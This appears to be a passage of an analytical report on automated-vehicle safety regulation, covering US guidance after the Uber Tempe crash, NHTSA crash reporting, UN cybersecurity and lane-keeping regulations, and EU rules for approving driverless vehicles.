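The voluntary system left gaps. At the time of the report, 16 companies had submitted self-assessments, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. The NTSB found that the 16 self-assessments varied considerably in detail and subject matter. But a compulsory self-assessment would not necessarily have prevented the Tempe crash. Uber could truthfully have written that it trained its operators for three weeks, banned phones and had a camera facing the driver's seat, and a reviewer who read only that might have been satisfied.

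The second recommendation would have been more useful, if NHTSA had used it to ask how often a manager watches the recordings, what brakes the car if the operator doesn't, and who is in charge of safety and what else that person does. NHTSA could have asked these questions without a standard test of how well an ADS recognises pedestrians, which NTSB admitted would be difficult to develop. NHTSA would also have had to check the answers, because Uber did not consistently follow its own written rules. For example, Uber required drug tests before employment and after crashes, but never tested the Tempe operator.

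### Three policy documents and no new evidence

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, known as AV 3.0, came out in October 2018, seven months after the crash. It extended the department's policy to lorries, buses and roads, and kept the 12 elements and voluntary self-assessments of the 2017 guidance. The department preferred to remove barriers and issue voluntary guidance rather than adopt "regulations that could stifle innovation". It argued that delaying tests until companies had eliminated every risk would delay technology that might save lives.

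That argument does not address NTSB's position. NTSB wanted somebody to check that a company had sensible safeguards before it tested an unfinished system among people who had not agreed to take part, and it never asked for every risk to be eliminated. In comments on AV 3.0 in December 2018, it told the department that manufacturers could not demonstrate safety by testing new technology on the road and should define system safety first.

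In AV 3.0, the U.S. Department of Transportation suggested that future safety standards might require manufacturers to put an ADS through a sophisticated obstacle course, with dummy vehicles and pedestrians of various sizes appearing at various speeds, distances and angles. The standards might also use simulation, since the law requires tests to be objective, repeatable and transparent, but not necessarily physical. The department also mentioned pedestrians who do not obey traffic laws. A test that included them could have exposed the weakness in Uber's software, but the department described it only as a possibility.

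The cybersecurity guidance in AV 3.0 mostly concerns coordination between public bodies. The department promised to work with the Department of Homeland Security, NIST and others, and told companies that they could share information about weaknesses anonymously through centres such as Auto-ISAC. It also addressed a gap in the 2017 guidance by advising states and cities to secure and test the digital infrastructure that supports automated driving. For example, a city following this advice would lock and test its traffic-light control cabinets, but it would not have to prove to a taxi company that it had done so.

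In January 2020 the White House joined the department in publishing *Ensuring American Leadership in Automated Vehicle Technologies*, known as AV 4.0 (National Science & Technology Council & U.S. Department of Transportation, 2020). It set out ten principles for 38 federal departments, agencies and other bodies. The first is safety, the second is cybersecurity, and the third includes privacy, which the department had dropped from its list of elements in 2017. Listing cybersecurity as a separate principle makes it more prominent, but doesn't help an engineer work out how an attack might affect the brakes.

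The principles go beyond the earlier guidance in two ways. The cybersecurity principle covers criminal or malicious use of automated vehicles, so it would apply to someone who used an automated taxi as a weapon without hacking it. Under the safety principle, the government promised to enforce existing laws against deceptive claims about what automated vehicles can do. This does not require companies to write self-assessments, but it could make those that do more careful about what they write.

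The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Vehicles Comprehensive Plan* (January 2021) responded to requests from Congress and its audit office for a better overview of the department's work. It described a new scheme called AV TEST, in which companies and states voluntarily gave the public information about road tests. Nine developers and ten states took part at the launch. Residents benefit from knowing where a company tests, but this gives them little basis for judging how well the company watches its operators.

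The plan also includes a chart of 20 voluntary standards. It lists ISO 26262 under vehicle development, the forerunner of ISO 21448 under perception, and ISO/SAE 21434, then unfinished, as the only standard under cybersecurity. A separate box for overall ADS safety contains UL 4600, a standard for judging whether a company has made a convincing safety case. The department encouraged the development of such standards but did not require companies to follow them. The chart does not show how the safety and cybersecurity analyses should fit together.

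None of the three documents required companies to produce evidence beyond what the 2017 guidance had already invited them to publish. However, the Comprehensive Plan referred to a notice that might eventually have led to such a requirement.

### The 2020 notice on a safety framework

NHTSA issued *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* in November 2020. It was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which means that the agency asked for comments before deciding whether to propose a rule. It wanted a way of defining, assessing and managing the safety of an ADS objectively, and it divided the work of an ADS into four functions:

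- Sensing means collecting information about the car and its surroundings, for example with radar.
- Perception means interpreting that information, such as recognising that an object is a pedestrian.
- Planning means deciding where the car should go and how it should get there.
- Control means carrying out the plan by steering, accelerating and braking.

The Tempe crash shows why the division is useful, since the car would have passed a test of its sensors and brakes alone. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so sensing worked. Perception failed, and planning relied on its incorrect output. The brakes would have responded to a command for a hard stop, but the ADS never sent one.

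According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's summary, NHTSA then envisaged both engineering and process measures for companies, with some administrative mechanism for applying them. An engineering measure sets a result that the vehicle must achieve, such as stopping for a dummy that crosses the road between two junctions, and NHTSA could turn it into a performance standard. A process measure concerns how the company works, such as whether it has a systematic way of finding hazards, as ISO 26262 and UL 4600 recommend.

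NHTSA did not choose between them. It thought a federal performance standard for an ADS might be premature, but was willing to consider how to use its powers in the meantime. Process measures were the more practical first step. An auditor could have discovered within a day that Uber had no safety plan, whereas a test of pedestrian recognition would have taken years to develop. But a company can have an excellent process and still build a car that misjudges pedestrians. A process rule is also harder to make objective, as the law requires, because two auditors may disagree about whether a hazard analysis is thorough.

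Cybersecurity was not one of the four functions, although an attack can affect any of them. Someone could blind a camera, put tape on a speed limit sign, falsify a map or forge a braking command. A company could demonstrate all four functions in ordinary traffic without showing that its car could withstand an attack. Process measures would have made it easier to include cybersecurity. Engineers can't write a fixed test for attacks that nobody has invented yet, but an auditor can check whether a company keeps looking for new ones.

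### Compulsory crash reports

On 29 June 2021, NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 driver assistance system. Unlike NHTSA's voluntary guidance, the order was binding, and a company that ignored it risked a civil penalty.

A crash had to be reported if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. In the Tempe crash, the operator grabbed the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the ADS off. If the rule had covered only crashes in which the system was still on at impact, Uber would not have had to report the woman's death.

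NHTSA amended the order in August 2021 and April 2023 without changing its basic structure. A third amendment, which took effect in June 2025, gave companies more time to report crashes and exempted some minor ones.

| Type of crash | Deadline in 2021 | Deadline from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | One day, with an update after ten days | Five days |
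| Level 2 system in use and a vehicle needed towing, with no more serious result | One day, with an update after ten days | No report |
| Less serious crash with an ADS in use | Monthly | Monthly, with a threshold of $1,000 for property damage |

Five days is still quick enough for NHTSA to open an investigation while most of the evidence exists. The $1,000 threshold is more debatable. It spares companies the paperwork for scratched bumpers, but a series of small scrapes can reveal a software fault before it hurts anybody.

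The reports do not include how many miles each company drove, so they cannot show whose cars are safer. If one company reports 50 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports 10 in 500,000, the second has four times the crash rate despite reporting fewer crashes.

Companies also differ in how well they detect crashes. A robotaxi operator has cameras on every car and staff who notice when one stops. The manufacturer of a privately owned car may hear about a crash only when the owner complains or sues, especially if the car doesn't send data to the manufacturer. A high total may therefore mean that a company is good at finding its crashes. NHTSA warns about both problems and adds that several companies may report the same crash.

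A crash record can also be falsely reassuring. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the death in Tempe. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. In the other two, the test car hit a bent post and a parked car. None of these incidents indicated that the software could not predict the path of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Reports of operators braking in time would have been more informative, but the order did not cover near misses.

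For the same reason, companies did not have to report a cyber incident without a crash. The order defined a crash as a physical impact that caused, or allegedly caused, damage, injury or death. If an intruder stopped every taxi in a city without causing a crash, the order would not require a report. If a van hit one of the stopped taxis, the operator might have to report the collision, but it could ask NHTSA to keep its description of the crash confidential, so the public might still not learn about the intruder.

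NHTSA might also learn of the attack from the manufacturer, which must notify the agency within five working days of deciding that its vehicles have a safety defect, whether or not anyone has crashed. That duty applies only if the manufacturer itself concludes that the weakness is a defect, and Fiat Chrysler avoided calling the Jeep's weakness a defect when it recalled the vehicle.

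## 2020 to 2024: UN rules make cybersecurity a condition of approval

By 2021, countries applying the UN Regulations had begun to require carmakers to show, before sale, how they kept attackers out of their vehicles. The United States required carmakers to report certain crashes that year, but not to provide this evidence. The World Forum had adopted three regulations in June 2020, which entered into force on 22 January 2021: No. 155 on cybersecurity, No. 156 on software updates and No. 157 on automated lane keeping. A company seeking approval for a car that drives itself on motorways has to satisfy all three.

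### Auditing the company

Before approving a vehicle under Regulation No. 155, an authority examines whether its manufacturer has a cybersecurity management system, meaning organised processes for finding, rating and treating cyber risks. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires the manufacturer to show how it identifies threats, tests its vehicles, keeps its risk assessments up to date and responds to attacks. These processes must continue after production ends, until the last vehicle of the type is off the road.

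The company also signs a declaration that it has these processes and will maintain them. NHTSA's 2016 letter would also have been signed, but NHTSA did not promise to verify its contents. Under the UN rules, the authority or its technical service checks the processes and, if satisfied, issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority can check again at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements. The company could then also lose the approvals of vehicle types that depend on the certificate.

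### Following a forged braking command

An annex to the regulation lists about 30 kinds of threat and sets out mitigations. The threats range from infected USB sticks to dishonest staff with access to the manufacturer's servers. One entry is "Malicious internal (e.g. CAN) messages". In the motorway car, such a message could be a forged braking command that arrives while a lorry is close behind and the person in the driver's seat is watching a film.

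The manufacturer must include this threat in its risk assessment of the vehicle type, because the authority must refuse approval if the company ignores anything on the list. The regulation does not prescribe a rating method, but its requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Engineers using that standard might give the forged command a risk value of 3 out of 5, as they did for the taxi.

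Next, the engineers choose a mitigation. The annex sets a firm requirement for most threats, but for malicious internal messages it states only that detection measures "should be considered". A company using the annex as a checklist could therefore consider detection and reject it. However, the main text requires the manufacturer to protect the vehicle against the risks it has identified, and to find another measure if the one in the annex is not sufficient. Detecting a forged command after the car has braked would not be sufficient, so the engineers might install a gateway that blocks all braking commands from the communication unit.

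The communication unit probably comes from a supplier, but the regulation requires the manufacturer to collect information through its supply chain and show that it manages the risks. The manufacturer will therefore have to write security requirements into its contracts. A supplier can protect its trade secrets from competitors. The authority must still receive enough information to do its checks, and it keeps that information confidential.

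Before applying for approval, the manufacturer tests whether the gateway works. The authority then checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a real vehicle, either alone or with the manufacturer. It must focus on risks that the assessment rated high. The forged braking command scored only 3, so the authority might never test the gateway. A company therefore benefits from rating a risk too low, because the low rating justifies weaker protection and makes an outside test less likely.

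Somebody might publish a tool for breaking into the communication unit two years after approval. The manufacturer must have processes to detect this, reassess the risk and respond "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define. At least once a year, the manufacturer must also report new attacks to the authority and confirm that its protective measures still work. If they do not, the authority can demand a remedy and can withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer's response is inadequate.

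Authorities also check on each other. At least 14 days before an authority first grants an approval, it must tell the others which methods and minimum performance levels it uses, and they can comment. Every country applying the regulation has to accept the approval, so without this check a manufacturer might look for the most lenient authority. The information goes into a secure database, and the buyer of the car sees only an approval mark. The European file is confidential, though it contains much more than a US self-assessment, which is public but may contain little.

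### When an update needs a new approval

A software update can change a vehicle after an authority has approved it. Regulation No. 156 therefore requires manufacturers to have a software update management system, which an authority also audits and certifies. The software company itemis says the rule covers workshop updates as well as wireless ones. Before each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects an existing approval.

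Manufacturers use a software identification number for each regulation that the software helps the car meet. The number for automated lane keeping is called R157SWIN. It identifies the approved software configuration, which may be spread over several computers, so that an inspector can match a car with its approval. If the number is not stored on the car, the manufacturer must declare which software versions the number covers.

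An update to the music player will normally affect no approval, so the manufacturer can record its assessment and release the update. Raising the top speed of a lane-keeping system from 60 to 130 km/h requires new tests and therefore at least an extension of the approval, with a new identification number. The authority can treat a small correction to the lane-keeping software as only a revision of the documents if the change is unlikely to have appreciable adverse effects. Under Regulation No. 157, "the foot controls" must also still meet the requirements, a phrase apparently left over from a rule about pedals.

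A security patch can involve all three regulations. If new gateway software changes how braking commands reach the brakes, the manufacturer has to tell the authority under No. 155, because the cybersecurity design has changed, and under No. 157, because the lane-keeping system may behave differently. The manufacturer handles the update itself under No. 156. The testing company UL Solutions notes that the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state if an update fails. Undoing a security patch this way would also bring back the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

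Cars that already have owners raise a further problem because national law governs registration. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, listed harmonising these laws as an open point in March 2021. Experts were still holding workshops on it in 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report from the GRVA Workshop on UN R155 implementation*.

### A Level 3 car in numbers

Regulation No. 157 was the first UN rule for approving an automated driving system. According to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), the original version applied only to passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, so it was mainly useful in traffic jams. In June 2022 the World Forum adopted amendments that raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed the system to change lanes. The system may drive only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier separating opposing traffic.

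UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets many performance thresholds, whereas the US guidance of 2017 contained none. For example, the higher the maximum speed, the further ahead the sensors must be able to detect an obstacle. The table also gives the distance a car needs to stop when braking at 5 m/s² and the time this leaves for a reaction. The regulation bases its detection ranges above 60 km/h on that braking rate.

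| Maximum speed | Required detection range | Stopping distance | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

If another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is greater than

*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the difference in speed. The formula allows the car 0.35 seconds before it brakes at 6 m/s². If the car is travelling at 60 km/h and a van pulls in at 30 km/h, the difference is 8.3 m/s and the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. The van must also hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If it cuts in closer than that, a crash does not in itself breach this requirement, although the system must still try to reduce the risk.

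The system must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h when the car is travelling at 60 km/h or less. At higher car speeds, it only has to "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision".

When the system cannot continue, it requests that the driver take over and intensifies the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop by itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, a car that does not slow down covers 361 metres in those ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so the system must be able to keep driving for at least half a kilometre after the request. To reduce the chance that the driver fails to respond, the system monitors signs such as blinking and head movements. It must also request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second.

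Numerical requirements cannot cover every situation, so the authority also audits the manufacturer's work on functional safety and on "operational safety", which roughly corresponds to SOTIF. The manufacturer must show that its system is free of unreasonable risk, meaning that it poses no more overall risk than a competent and careful human driver. The authority inspects the hazard analysis, often at the company's offices, and spot-checks whether the arguments make sense and whether the engineers have done what they describe. It also chooses track tests, watches the car in real traffic and simulates a fault in at least one component.

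The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, but under the 2023 text that system has no certificate that expires. Authorities therefore had to renew their approval of a company's cybersecurity processes every three years but had no such deadline for its safety processes. In September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum's working party on automated vehicles supported a British and German proposal to align these continuing checks with the newer rule on driver assistance, which requires manufacturers to demonstrate their safety management every three years.

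### Safety and security in separate files

Regulation No. 157 requires that cyberattacks not impair the automated lane-keeping system. Manufacturers prove this by complying with Regulation No. 155, so a motorway car with this system has its hazard analysis in one file and its threat analysis in another.

The UNECE rules do connect safety and cybersecurity. The safety audit must cover attacks that affect safety, though the manufacturer may use the analysis it prepared for Regulation No. 155. The manufacturer's safety and cybersecurity departments must have "effective communication channels". Auditors must be competent in ISO 26262 and the forerunner of ISO 21448, and able to link safety to cybersecurity.

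Auditors could still miss a conflict despite these connections, depending on what they check. Suppose the motorway car stops abruptly as soon as it detects a cyberattack, which is a protective measure in the cybersecurity file but a hazard in the safety file. The manufacturer has to list the severe failures that make the car begin its stop immediately, without the ten-second wait, but this response may be missing from the list because a detected attack is not necessarily a failure. An auditor who compares the list with the attack response plan will notice the discrepancy, but one who accepts the No. 155 certificate as proof that somebody has dealt with cybersecurity probably won't.

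The fault tests are unlikely to show how a car would respond to an attack. The authority simulates faults in individual components and, under the regulation, "shall not check" how the system reacts to several simultaneous failures. This is reasonable for random faults, which seldom coincide, but an intruder could forge a braking command and silence a sensor at the same moment. The cybersecurity tests check whether the manufacturer has installed the measures it documented, so a car can pass both sets of tests without anyone having attacked it while it was driving itself.

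### What has changed in practice

In the EU, Regulation No. 155 became compulsory for new vehicle types on 6 July 2022 and for all newly registered vehicles on 7 July 2024. Great Britain followed for new types on 1 June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance* by the security company VicOne. For types approved before July 2024, a manufacturer that could not have developed the car under a certified management system only had to show that it had "adequately considered" cybersecurity, so some cars on the road today were approved on easier terms.

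Even so, the rule ended the sale of some older designs. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car's electronics did not comply. This is good evidence that authorities and manufacturers take the deadline seriously, but much weaker evidence that the cars still on sale are hard to hack. A company may drop a model because proving its security costs too much, whether or not anyone could hack it.

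Cybersecurity was new to some of the authorities, and Japan and the forum's secretariat had organised ten workshops on applying the rule by May 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report of the Workshop on UN R155 Implementation*. Participants in a workshop later that year concluded that the regulation had its main effect through the threat analysis it requires, and they warned against turning the annex into a checklist, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The forged braking command shows why, since the annex's entry alone would have required too little of the company. But this evidence is the judgement of people who apply the rule, and they did not compare the number of successful attacks before and after it.

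### Can an audit show that a car resists attack?

One criticism of Regulation No. 155 is that it certifies good intentions, and that only an attack on the actual car would show whether it is secure. A company can run an exemplary management system and still sell a car with an open port. An auditor who finds a signed risk assessment, trained staff and a prompt procedure for patches may still miss that port.

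The usual reply is that fixed tests soon become outdated. If the forum had responded to the Jeep recall with a test for the radio's open port, manufacturers would have closed that port and attackers would have looked for another way in. Amending a UN Regulation also takes at least six months after adoption, while an attacker can change methods in an afternoon. The regulation's clause on encryption avoids this problem by referring to "consensus standards" instead of naming an algorithm that someone may later break. An authority also has to examine the company itself, because no test before sale can show whether the company will respond to a weakness discovered five years later.

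This argument for process audits is convincing, but it does not rule out attacks by independent testers. An authority could give them a car and a few weeks, and let them choose their own methods. The test would stay current because the testers would bring the latest tools. However, two teams would find different vulnerabilities, which is a problem when dozens of countries have to accept one authority's result. Less uniform results seem acceptable for a car whose driver may be watching a film. The regulation already allows authorities to test beyond the risks rated high, so a strict authority could begin without an amendment.

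### What the 1998 Agreement offers

The United States does not apply Regulation No. 155 because the country belongs only to the 1998 Agreement. In 2022 the forum issued recommendations on cybersecurity and software updates for members of that agreement, and it amended them in 2023. Governments can use the recommendations to write their own rules, but the recommendations do not require them to certify a management system or inspect a car. An American manufacturer must meet No. 155 for the cars it sells in Europe and may well choose to use the same electronics at home.

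Part of the difficulty is that No. 155 relies on cooperation between approval authorities. China, also outside the 1958 Agreement, told the working party that it could not do the peer review without access to the authorities' database. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the US expert suggested developing the recommendations further to address this problem. Canada took an approach closer to the American one and issued a voluntary self-assessment tool for vehicle cybersecurity, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* describes.

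### Amendments proposed in 2025 and 2026

Germany proposed in August 2025 that the authority approving a vehicle must also have issued the company's cybersecurity certificate. It later reported that splitting the work between two authorities had caused problems with assessment and enforcement in one case. France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK joined the proposal in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The manufacturers' association OICA and two other industry groups objected that a company would need several approvals for one management system. They preferred to let authorities agree to use each other's certificates. A meeting on 3 September 2026 ended without consensus (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Germany has the better argument on safety, because an authority that has never seen how a company rates its risks will find it hard to judge an individual rating. But requiring the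 whole audit file to be shared might achieve much the same with less paperwork.

The UK pointed out that Regulation No. 155 makes manufacturers manage risks from their suppliers but not from their customers. This gap matters especially for driverless taxis, whose operators are customers. If an operator can switch off the automated driving system remotely, someone who breaks into the operator's office computers may be able to do so too. The UK wants manufacturers to identify such risks and tell operators which minimum protections their workstations need. The informal group on cybersecurity decided in summer 2026 that the proposal needed more work, and in September it invited members to consider a general update of the annex.

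Other proposals concern vehicles modified after approval, such as a van converted into an ambulance. One would waive a new assessment for equipment with negligible cyber risk, including ordinary appliances that draw only power from the vehicle. The UK also wants to let authorities approve certain electronic components separately, at first only those that draw power or read data through an approved interface. In November 2026 Japan's traffic safety laboratory was still asking whether the component maker or the vehicle manufacturer would need the certificate for installing them.

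In May 2026 Germany asked what legal basis the rules have for duties that continue after production ends, and what happens if the manufacturer has gone out of business. The manufacturer's cars would still be on the road and need security patches, but withdrawing its certificate would no longer pressure anyone to write them.

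## 2021 to 2026: approving driverless vehicles in the EU, Germany and the UK

UN Regulation No. 157 is written for vehicles in which somebody in the driver's seat can take over. A driverless minibus may have no driver's seat, and until June 2026 the World Forum had no regulation under which an authority could approve such a vehicle. In the meantime, Germany, the European Union and the United Kingdom wrote their own rules. Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021, the European Commission issued technical rules in 2022, and the UK Parliament passed an Act in 2024.

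### Six sources of evidence

No single test can show that a vehicle drives safely everywhere it may go, so the UN developed a method that combines several kinds of evidence. In 2023 the World Forum adopted an updated version of this method, UNECE's *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2023). GlobalAutoRegs records that the work was then in a "pre-regulatory phase", and the guidelines were not binding. The EU already required much the same combination of evidence by law.

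Engineers start with a catalogue of scenarios, such as a driverless minibus turning right at a junction while a cyclist beside it rides straight on. Five "pillars" draw on this catalogue: simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit and monitoring in service.

| Evidence | What it can show about the turn | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | Which versions of the turn the engineers considered | Versions nobody thought of |
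| Simulation | How the software handles thousands of speeds, distances and kinds of weather | Whether real sensors and cyclists behave like the simulated ones |
| Track tests | Whether the real minibus stops for a dummy cyclist every time | How it copes with unscripted traffic |
| Road tests | How it deals with real cyclists, including one who waves it through | Near collisions, which testers cannot safely stage in traffic |
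| Audit | Whether the company found the hazard and would notice a fault | How the minibus actually drives |
| In-service monitoring | How often the turn goes wrong in daily use | Anything before the service starts |

According to DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), guidance from the French transport ministry, the catalogue should include foreseeable unsafe behaviour by others, such as driving the wrong way or suddenly crossing the road. The vehicle doesn't have to avoid every such collision, so someone still has to decide what performance is good enough in each scenario.

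The six sources are also less independent than they appear in the table. If nobody thought of a cyclist carrying a ladder, the case will be missing from the simulations and the track tests, and the auditor may not notice the omission. Only real traffic is likely to reveal it. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) therefore treats driving experience as a source of new scenarios as well as a check on old ones.

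### What the EU requires of the vehicle

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies directly in every member state. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that drive a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. An on-board or remote operator may tell the vehicle to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre while it is stationary, but may not drive it.

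Many of the requirements are general. The vehicle must obey local traffic rules, recognise when it is about to leave its operational design domain, and come to a safe stop if it cannot continue. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s² during that stop. Others are numerical. If another vehicle cuts in, the minibus must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is greater than

*v* / (2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

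where *v* is the difference in speed, *β* the hardest braking the regulation assumes, *ρ* the 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and *τ* the time the brakes take to reach full force. For passengers wearing seat belts, *β* is 6 m/s² and *τ* is 0.3 seconds. If passengers are standing, *β* falls to 2.4 m/s² and *τ* to 0.12 seconds, because hard braking would throw them to the floor.

| Difference in speed | Limit with belted passengers | Limit with standing passengers |
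|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 0.74 s |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 1.90 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

If a van cuts in while travelling 30 km/h slower than a driverless minibus with belted passengers, the minibus must avoid a collision if the gap is at least 7.9 metres. This is slightly stricter than Regulation No. 157, which sets the gap at 8.7 metres for a car on a motorway. With standing passengers, the gap for the minibus doubles to 15.8 metres. If a cyclist cuts in, however, the Commission assumes braking at 6 m/s² even when passengers are standing. Some of them may fall, but hitting the cyclist would be worse.

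At speeds up to 60 km/h, the minibus must also avoid hitting a pedestrian crossing in full view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. The Uber test car in Tempe was travelling at 71 km/h, so this rule would not have covered that crash, though a general duty to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions would have. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, the minibus only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The child could therefore still be hit at 10 km/h if the minibus was travelling at 30 km/h, or at 30 km/h if it was travelling at 50 km/h.

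### One death in ten million hours

Under the EU regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. In a footnote, the Commission suggests a threshold of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The figure is "indicative", and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

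It is easy to calculate how much driving would demonstrate such a rate. If deaths occur at random at a rate *λ*, the probability of none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *λ*, the manufacturer needs this probability to be no more than 0.05. That requires *λT* to be about 3, so

*T* = 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours.

A hundred test vehicles driving day and night would take 34 years to complete 30 million hours. One death in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. Even a vehicle twice as safe as the target would have only a 22% chance of completing the 30 million hours without a death, so it would probably fail the first attempt.

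Commercial service would also be slow to supply the evidence, because the EU has limited most driverless vehicle types to 1,500 registrations a year. If a manufacturer put 1,500 minibuses on the road at the start of each year and each ran for ten hours a day, the fleet would take almost three years to reach 30 million hours, and the software would probably have changed many times by then.

The manufacturer therefore cannot prove the death rate by driving before approval and has to rely on other evidence, such as counts of more frequent events. If human drivers cause ten serious injuries for every death, three million hours without a serious injury would demonstrate the corresponding injury rate. But inferring deaths from injuries assumes that the ratio is the same for software. A minibus that never hits parked cars but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian would have few minor crashes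 and too many deaths.

A rate per hour also allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometre. It allows a shuttle at 15 km/h one death per 150 million kilometres, and a lorry at 80 km/h one per 800 million.

As well as setting a requirement for average risk, the Commission requires the manufacturer to show that risk does not rise in any safety-relevant scenario. A minibus that prevented many rear-end collisions would still fail if it caused extra deaths among cyclists at right turns. This rule is fairer to cyclists, but compliance is even harder to prove statistically because each scenario accounts for only a fraction of the deaths. In practice, manufacturers will have to rely on simulation, tests and the quality of their engineers' reasoning to show that risk does not rise at right turns.

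### What the authority examines

Before an authority approves the minibus, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system. The authority audits how the company designs, tests and releases its software, whether its safety and cybersecurity departments talk to each other, and how it would find and fix problems in vehicles already on the road. The certificate lasts at most three years. Uber's test division had no safety plan or safety manager in 2018, so it almost certainly could not have obtained one.

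The authority then assesses the minibus itself. It inspects the hazard analysis, which must trace possible harms back to their causes and failed parts forward to their effects. The authority keeps the main documents for at least ten years after production ends. The most detailed analyses stay with the manufacturer, where the authority can inspect them.

Simulation gets its own set of rules, because a manufacturer could otherwise produce millions of flawless virtual miles with a flawed simulator. The manufacturer has to

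- record who built the simulator, who uses it and which data they fed into it;
- check the code for errors, and find out which inputs affect the results most;
- run the same scenarios in simulation and in reality, and compare them;
- estimate the remaining uncertainty and add a safety margin to match.

If the comparison shows that the real minibus stops up to half a metre further on than the simulated one, a simulated stop 30 centimetres short of the cyclist should count as a possible collision. The weak point is that the manufacturer sets the required accuracy itself. It must justify its choice, and the authority may, but need not, run physical tests to check.

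Simulation cannot replace the tests that the authority carries out or watches. In one, the vehicle turns right while a cyclist goes straight on at 15 km/h. In another, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for a manhole cover or a small branch. The authority chooses the speeds, positions and other details, which addresses NHTSA's concern in 2016 that a manufacturer could program a car to pass a fixed test. However, it also means that two authorities may test the same minibus differently.

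Much therefore depends on judgement. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) provided technical explanations for the Commission in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*. CCAM's *Interpretation of EU Regulation on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems* mentions six appendices of examples and resources. Experts from a Commission working group on motor vehicles contributed, which may help keep national practices consistent.

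### Attacks and the annual report

The regulation has one section on functional safety and "operational safety" (roughly SOTIF), and another on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity section is short because it refers the manufacturer to UN Regulations No. 155 and No. 156. As under Regulation No. 157, the manufacturer may reuse its No. 155 analysis for the attacks that its safety analysis must cover. The model assessment report has a line for checking that the cybersecurity certificate covers the driving system, so a hurried assessor could again miss a conflict between the safety and cybersecurity files.

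Some of the safety tests also help against attackers. The authority must check how the vehicle reacts to critical situations such as a lost connection or an absent remote operator. If the minibus stops safely when the connection drops, it doesn't matter much whether a mast failed or somebody jammed the signal. The fault tests are less helpful because, like those for the motorway car, they cover only one fault at a time.

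Once the minibus is in service, the manufacturer has to report events to the authorities on three timescales.

| Event | First report due |
|---|---|
| Collision with an injury needing medical help, an airbag deployment or damage above "a certain threshold" | Without delay |
| Driving outside the operational design domain, or failing to reach a minimal risk condition when necessary | Within a month |
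| Cybersecurity events, tampering and communication problems | In the annual report |

The regulation does not specify the damage threshold. The deadline for reporting attacks is a more serious weakness. If an attacker brought every minibus in a city to a safe stop and nobody was hurt, the manufacturer might not have to report it under these rules until the end of the year. It would have to report within a month only if it changed the vehicles to remove a newly discovered, unreasonable risk.

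The annual EU reports give figures per hour or per kilometre, so an authority can calculate crash rates, which NHTSA cannot do from the American crash reports alone. But the EU reports go to authorities and the Commission, with no provision for publishing them.

### The limit of 1,500 vehicles

The European Commission originally planned to adopt rules for approving unlimited numbers of vehicles by July 2024. It first lifted the limit in March 2026, and only for parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that the technology is ready for large-scale production, and that UN rules on steering and braking now accommodate cars that also have a normal driving mode. It adds an annex of requirements and test scenarios for parking areas, where cars move very slowly.

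The amendment also widens the definition of automated parking, so a car no longer has to stay within a predefined facility as long as it stays within its operational design domain. A companion measure described by the Council of the EU allows authorities to approve complete vehicles with such systems. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) calls the change a major step forward. That is true for carmakers that sell parking systems, but companies that want to run thousands of identical driverless taxis still face the limit.

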